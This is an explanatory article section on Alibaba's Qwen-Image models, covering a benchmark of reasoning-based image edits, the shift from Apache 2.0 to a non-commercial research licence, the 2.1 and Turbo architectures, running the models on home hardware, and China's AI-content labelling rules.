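### Edits that need reasoning

Some instructions don't describe the result directly. A user may ask how a scene will look several hours later, or want the model to draw the shortest path through a maze. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing*, tested 58 editing systems on 1,000 such tasks in October, in English and Chinese. The tasks fall into six groups:

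- Temporal tasks ask for an earlier or later state.
- Causal tasks ask for the effect of an action.
- Spatial tasks involve positions, shapes and viewpoints.
- Logical tasks include puzzles, paths and patterns.
- Counterfactual tasks change a familiar fact or correct an impossible object.
- Hybrid tasks combine these skills in three to five successive edits.

Gemini models rate each result from 1 to 5 for correct reasoning, preservation of the original and visual quality. A task counts as solved only if the picture gets 5 points on all three. This is a strict rule, so an unsolved task can still have produced a usable picture. These are the percentages of tasks solved with English instructions:

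| Tasks | Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | Qwen-Image-2.0 | Qwen-Image-2.1 | Qwen-Image-3.0 | GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 22.0 | 44.0 | 21.5 | 58.5 | 67.5 |
| Causal | 24.5 | 47.0 | 25.5 | 47.5 | 69.0 |
| Spatial | 23.5 | 36.0 | 24.5 | 41.0 | 64.0 |
| Logical | 4.5 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 36.0 | 27.0 |
| Counterfactual | 17.0 | 36.0 | 16.0 | 49.0 | 72.0 |
| Hybrid | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.0 | 39.0 |
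| All | 17.1 | 30.3 | 16.3 | 44.9 | 56.6 |

With Chinese instructions, version 2.0 solved 29.4% of the tasks, version 2.1 solved 17.0% and version 3.0 solved 46.3%. The best model, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, solved 55.5%. The language of the instructions made little difference to these totals. Version 2.0's results for individual groups of tasks changed more, with temporal tasks rising to 51.5% and causal tasks falling to 37.0%, so small differences between groups are not very reliable.

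Qwen-Image-2.0 solved nearly twice as many tasks as Edit-2511, the specialised editor it replaced. Its main weakness was logic, where it solved 13 of 200 tasks in English, and it solved none of the 100 hybrid tasks. On causal tasks, it solved 58.8% of those that needed everyday knowledge, such as how a material breaks or bends, but only 27.5% of those that required it to work out an amount, a reading or an order from the image.

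Version 3.0 improved most on logical and hybrid tasks, where version 2.0 was weakest. These tasks make up 30% of the test but account for almost two thirds of the gain between the two versions. Version 3.0 was hardly better than 2.0 on causal tasks.

Version 2.1, whose weights are open, solved about half as many tasks as 2.0. Both versions solved 32.1% in English on the small share of tasks with several source images. Yang and colleagues used 2.0 through Alibaba's service, so part of its lead could come from software around the image model, such as a prompt enhancer. They didn't test this for the Qwen models.

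The researchers also tested how much such software could add to another model, FLUX.2 Klein 9B, which solved 12.9% of the English tasks by itself. They combined it with a language model that worked out the desired result, tools for puzzles and exact drawing, and a second model that checked each attempt. The combined system solved 48.0%, more than Qwen-Image-3.0, although the researchers had not retrained the image model. On logical tasks, the share solved rose from 0.5% to 39.0%. Much of the difficulty in these edits is therefore working out what the picture should show, which a better image model alone may not solve.

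## Weights, licences and later versions to December 2026

Alibaba kept Qwen-Image-2.0 as a hosted service, so developers could not download it and build a system around it, as they can with FLUX.2 Klein. In February 2026, many had expected Alibaba to release the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence it had used for its 2025 image models. In September, it published the weights of a different model, Qwen-Image-2.1, under a licence that rules out commercial use.

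### The missing weights of Qwen-Image-2.0

Alibaba had not released the weights of Qwen-Image-2.0 by late July, and it probably never did. After the release of 2.1, Cornelißen (2026), in *Modell-News*, checked the licences of 2.1's predecessors on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and listed four under Apache 2.0 (Qwen-Image, Qwen-Image-Edit, Qwen-Image-Layered and Qwen-Image-2512). Qwen-Image-2.0 was not among them. In October, the researchers who tested edits that need reasoning still used Qwen-Image-2.0 through Alibaba's service. This evidence is indirect, but so many people were waiting for the weights that a release would have been hard to miss.

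Some companies that sell access to 2.0 call it open source. Their pages are poor evidence of this unless they link to the model's files and licence, since a seller may have reused the description of the 2025 models.

Without the weights, users have to send confidential pictures to a hosted service to run the model on them, and they can't keep using a version that Alibaba withdraws. Researchers can't test one of Alibaba's main claims by training the model further on generation alone and checking whether its editing improves.

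### Qwen-Image-3.0

Alibaba announced Qwen-Image-3.0 in July 2026, again without releasing the weights. The company says the model accepts prompts of up to 4,500 tokens, compared with 1,000 for version 2.0, supports 12 languages and can draw legible text as small as 10 pixels high.

The longer prompts address a limit of 2.0, where a dense slide could use up most of the 1,000 tokens. But the more text a page has, the more likely it is to contain an error. Even at 99.9% accuracy per character, a 3,000-character page would be free of errors only about 5% of the time, compared with 72% for the much shorter *Orchid Pavilion Preface*.

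Characters 10 pixels high are also hard for the VAE to reproduce. With the sixteenfold compression of version 2.0, such a character is smaller than the area covered by one latent position, so the decoder must restore all its strokes from one or two lists of numbers. That may be enough for a simple letter but not for a Chinese character with 15 strokes. "Legible" can also mean that a reader recognises the word from its context, even if some strokes are wrong.

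Alibaba published no table of benchmark scores at launch. The evidence came later from voters and from researchers who found version 3.0 clearly better than 2.0 at edits that need reasoning.

### Qwen-Image-2.1

Qwen-Image-2.1 came out on 20 September, two months after 3.0. Like 2.0, it generates and edits images with one set of weights. Its transformer has 7 billion parameters. According to *Qwen-Image-2.1*, Unsloth's guide to running the model locally, its condition encoder is the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the same size PixVerse lists for version 2.0.

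The transformer in 2.1 has 32 single-stream layers, so text and image tokens pass through the same weights. The Decoder also describes 2.0 as a single-stream model. The two versions therefore look closely related, though Alibaba could have trained 2.1 from scratch on different data.

Version 2.1 generates images in several shapes, such as 2752 × 1536 for widescreen, each with about as many pixels as a 2048 × 2048 square. Unsloth recommends that both dimensions be divisible by 32. That would fit image tokens that each cover 32 × 32 pixels, which is one of the two possible arrangements for version 2.0. But the recommendation could also come from Qwen3-VL, which divides pictures into squares of that size.

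Version 2.0 normally takes 40 steps with guidance, which requires 80 passes through the network. Unsloth's guide also recommends 40 steps for 2.1, but with a guidance scale of 1, which switches guidance off and halves the number of passes to 40. The 2.1 network may have learned to make guided predictions directly, as the merged model did in Alibaba's reinforcement learning experiments. The guide also lists settings for another program, stable-diffusion.cpp, with 20 steps and a guidance scale of 6, which also require 40 passes and therefore about the same amount of computation.

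#### Processing the input images once

Version 2.1 accepts up to ten reference images, such as a person, a jacket and a room to combine. In an ordinary editing model, each added image slows every denoising step because the network reprocesses the reference images each time. Version 2.1 uses attention masks, which determine which tokens can draw on which others, so it can process the reference images once and store the results.

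Suppose a user supplies ten photos of 1024 × 1024 pixels and wants one new picture of the same size. If each token covers 16 × 16 pixels, each picture has 4,096 tokens. A program that uses the masks would work like this:

1. The VAE compresses the photos into latents, which gives 40,960 clean tokens.
2. These tokens pass through the transformer once. In each layer, the program stores two lists of numbers for each token, its key and its value. Other tokens use the key to decide how relevant the token is and the value to take information from it.
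3. At every denoising step, only the 4,096 noisy tokens of the new picture pass through the transformer. They draw on one another and on the stored keys and values.
4. After the last step, the program deletes the stored numbers and the VAE's decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

This works because the mask stops the clean tokens from attending to the noisy ones. Without it, the clean tokens' keys and values would change whenever the new picture changed, so the stored copies would be out of date after one step. The noise-level adjustments applied to the clean tokens must also stay the same from step to step, which is reasonable because those tokens contain no noise.

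Without the cache, 45,056 tokens would pass through the network at each of the 40 steps, or about 1.8 million in total, not counting the prompt. With it, the total is 40,960 for the photos plus 163,840 for the new picture, about a ninth as many. With a single source image, the cache saves only about half. The saving also shrinks with fewer steps, because there are fewer repetitions to avoid. With eight steps and ten photos, the cache cuts the total to about a fifth.

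However, the cache can take up a lot of memory. Alibaba's announced sizes are consistent with a transformer that represents each token with 4,096 numbers. If it stored full keys and values at two bytes per number, each token would need about half a megabyte across the 32 layers. One photo would take up 2.1 GB, and ten would take 21 GB. The cache would be considerably smaller if each token covered more of the image or if attention heads shared keys and values, but ten reference photos could still be too many for a graphics card with little memory.

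The mask might also affect quality. In an unmasked network, the tokens of a source photo can change in response to the new picture as it forms, for instance to emphasise the sleeve of a jacket once the pose is clear. The mask prevents this, so the noisy tokens alone must select the relevant details. Training one model with the mask and one without would show how much this matters.

#### Transparency and marked regions

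Version 2.1 can generate pictures with a transparent background, edit transparent layers and cut an object out of a photo. Qwen-Image-Layered could already split a picture into transparent layers, but it was a separate model.

Direct generation avoids a common problem with cut-outs. Suppose a dark hair with a brightness of 40 covers half of a pixel, and the white background behind it has a brightness of 255. The pixel then has a brightness of about 148. If a simple tool cuts the pixel out as fully opaque, it stays at 148 when a designer puts it on a black background, and the hair gets a pale edge. A model that instead gives the pixel a brightness of 40 and an opacity of 0.5 produces the correct value on black, which is 20.

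Cornelißen reports that users can also circle the part of an image they want to edit, paint over it or supply a separate mask. This is easier than describing a location such as "the third window from the left". With a separate mask, software can copy the original pixels back outside the masked area, which greatly reduced unwanted changes in the tests of Qwen-Image-Edit.

The company claims that version 2.1 also preserves faces better in portraits, and text, texture and shape better in product photos (杨, 2026, *Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro 和 Turbo API 上线千问 AI 平台*). But in the October test of edits that need reasoning, 2.1 solved only about half as many tasks as 2.0, so the higher version number doesn't necessarily mean a better editor.

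### From Apache 2.0 to a research licence

The weights of version 2.1 are available on Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models, under the Qwen Research License Agreement. This licence allows people to use, copy, share and modify the model for non-commercial purposes only. Companies that want to use it commercially have to email Alibaba's Hangzhou Tongyi Laboratory to ask for a separate licence.

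| Model | Release | Weights | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | August 2025 | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-Layered | December 2025 | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | December 2025 | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | February 2026 | No release found | – |
| Qwen-Image-3.0 | July 2026 | Not at launch | – |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | September 2026 | Yes | Qwen Research |
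| Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo | October 2026 | Yes | Qwen Research |

Apache 2.0 lets a company build a model into a product, change it and sell the result without asking permission, as long as it keeps the required notices. NVIDIA, for example, hosts the original Qwen-Image and describes it as ready for commercial use. Alibaba can't withdraw the licence from people who comply with it, so the 2025 models remain available on the same terms.

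"Open weights" is a more accurate term for version 2.1 than "open source", because its licence excludes commercial use, which an open-source licence can't do by the usual definition. TechNode and many other news reports call it open source.

Because of the change, developers who already use Qwen-Image in a product can't simply replace it with 2.1. Cornelißen expects many of them to stay with the older, weaker models. A small company could ask for a commercial licence, but it can't plan around one until it knows whether Alibaba will agree and what Alibaba will charge. *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images* reports that some observers noticed the loss of Apache 2.0.

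Researchers and hobbyists lose much less. A research licence is better for them than another closed model because it lets them study the weights, train them further and publish their changes, none of which they can do with 2.0.

Alibaba probably chose the research licence because it wants to earn money from the model. Training is expensive, and an Apache licence would let any cloud company host the model and compete with Alibaba on price. Alibaba still benefits from outside experiments and bug reports but keeps control of paid use. Black Forest Labs made a similar choice in 2024 with two models of the same size. It released FLUX.1 [schnell], which needs only a few steps, under Apache 2.0 and the stronger but slower FLUX.1 [dev] under a non-commercial licence.

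The timing fits this explanation. On 11 October, three weeks after releasing 2.1, Alibaba opened paid access to a Pro and a Turbo version through its API. 杨 lists online shops, marketing and design tools as the intended uses. Businesses can therefore build on version 2.1, most simply by paying Alibaba for access.

Alibaba still uses Apache 2.0 for some models. In August it released Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that also understands images and video, under that licence (Popular AI, 2026, *Qwen3.8-27B requirements*). The stricter terms for 2.1 therefore look like a decision about image models, or about this one in particular.

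The restriction matters most to companies that could otherwise choose between Alibaba's service and their own computers. A furniture shop that makes a hundred pictures a month would probably use the API anyway. A manufacturer may not want to send unreleased designs to an outside service, but it can't use 2.1 locally for its business without a separate agreement. An older Qwen model is the safer choice for such a company if the quality is good enough.

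### Running version 2.1 at home

Like version 2.0, the full model needs about 30 GB of memory, more than the 24 GB on a high-end consumer card like Nvidia's RTX 3090. To run it on such a card, users can store the weights less precisely or offload some of them, which means keeping them in the computer's main memory and moving them to the card when needed. Martindale (2026) writes in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* that the model can run on an RTX 3090 and produce an image in less than 30 seconds.

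Unsloth suggests these settings as a starting point. They are estimates, not tested minimums:

| Hardware | Weights | Image size |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics card with 12–16 GB | 4-bit | 1024 × 1024 |
| Graphics card with 24 GB | 8-bit | 512 × 512 |
| Graphics card with 24 GB | 4-bit | 1024 × 1024 |
| No graphics card, 12–16 GB of main memory | 4-bit, with a compressed encoder | – |

With the 8-bit weights, a 24 GB card can generate only small images because the compressed transformer takes up about 7 GB and the uncompressed encoder another 16 GB, which leaves very little memory for the computation itself. Unsloth says the 8-bit version can run on a 6 GB card with offloading. Moving the weights back and forth may slow it down, however.

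Unsloth tested the two common 8-bit formats, INT8 and FP8, using LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, where lower is better. INT8 averaged 0.064, with a worst case of 0.167, while FP8 averaged 0.112, with a worst case of 0.329. INT8 is the better choice by this measure, and its file is only 2% larger. But LPIPS is a poor test of spelling, because one wrong stroke hardly changes the overall look of a picture. Anyone who wants to use compressed weights for posters would need to check the text separately.

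The smaller transformer has a clear size advantage over the 2025 models. According to Unsloth's *如何在 ComfyUI 中运行 Diffusion Image GGUFs*, a 4-bit version of Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 takes up 13.1 GB. At the same number of bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter transformer would take up about 4.6 GB. Unsloth advises against going below 3 bits because diffusion models are very sensitive to lost precision.

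Software support was still incomplete in September. Unsloth's own program could use 2.1 to generate images but not to edit them, and it allowed at most 2048 pixels per side, which excludes most of the model's native non-square formats. Qwen provides instructions for doing both tasks with Diffusers, a widely used code library, but this requires writing a little code.

Version 2.1 also competes with other small models that both generate and edit images, including Swift-Image and GLM-Image, which has 16 billion parameters. For local use, the licence and the memory the whole system needs can matter more than a small difference in quality.

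### The eight-step Turbo version

Alibaba released Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo in October. According to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba Qwen Releases Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, an 8-Step 7B Image Model* (2026), it generates and edits images in eight steps instead of 40. The architecture is the same, and the speed comes from distillation. Turbo can still produce images at the full 2048-pixel resolution.

If neither version uses guidance, Turbo needs a fifth as many passes as the standard version. If the standard version takes 30 seconds to make a picture, including two seconds for the encoder and the VAE, Turbo would take about eight seconds. Turbo needs just as much memory, however, because it has the same number of parameters.

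In May, the Qwen team had described a four-pass version of 2.0, which kept little of the improvement that reinforcement learning brought to text-heavy images. Eight passes give the network more chances to correct errors, which may help with small text, but users who need accurate lettering should compare Turbo with the standard version before switching.

Turbo is faster than the standard version but has the same research licence, so it gives companies no new rights. The licence also applies to modified copies. The Hugging Face user abenzerps offers compressed files for Nvidia cards, Apple computers and other hardware in *Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo-Quantized*, all under the research licence.

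### Safeguards and labels

The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes only one safeguard, a filter that removed sexual and offensive pictures from the training data. It doesn't describe a watermark or a test of how often the model produces harmful images. The filter makes it harder for the model to draw such pictures, but it can't prevent misuse of ordinary abilities, such as using the model's ability to keep a person's face the same in a new scene to make a believable picture of something that person never did.

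A hosted service can add more protection by checking prompts and finished images. Qwen Chat filters content, as the user who asked for an infographic about the Tiananmen Square protests found. With downloaded weights, the person running the model decides whether to use such checks. Anyone with some technical knowledge can remove a filter or visible watermark added by separate software, and can train the model further on pictures that Alibaba had excluded.

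China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Online services that generate images for the public must add a visible label to the picture and hidden information to the file, including who produced it. A service may leave out the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling the picture, but it must then keep a record for at least six months.

These rules work best when a picture stays on the platform where it was made. A screenshot loses the hidden information, and cropping can remove a label in the corner. The rules are also much easier to enforce against a large company like Alibaba than against someone running version 2.1 at home, possibly outside China. The research licence doesn't solve this problem, because a ban on commercial use is unlikely to deter someone who wants to deceive others.
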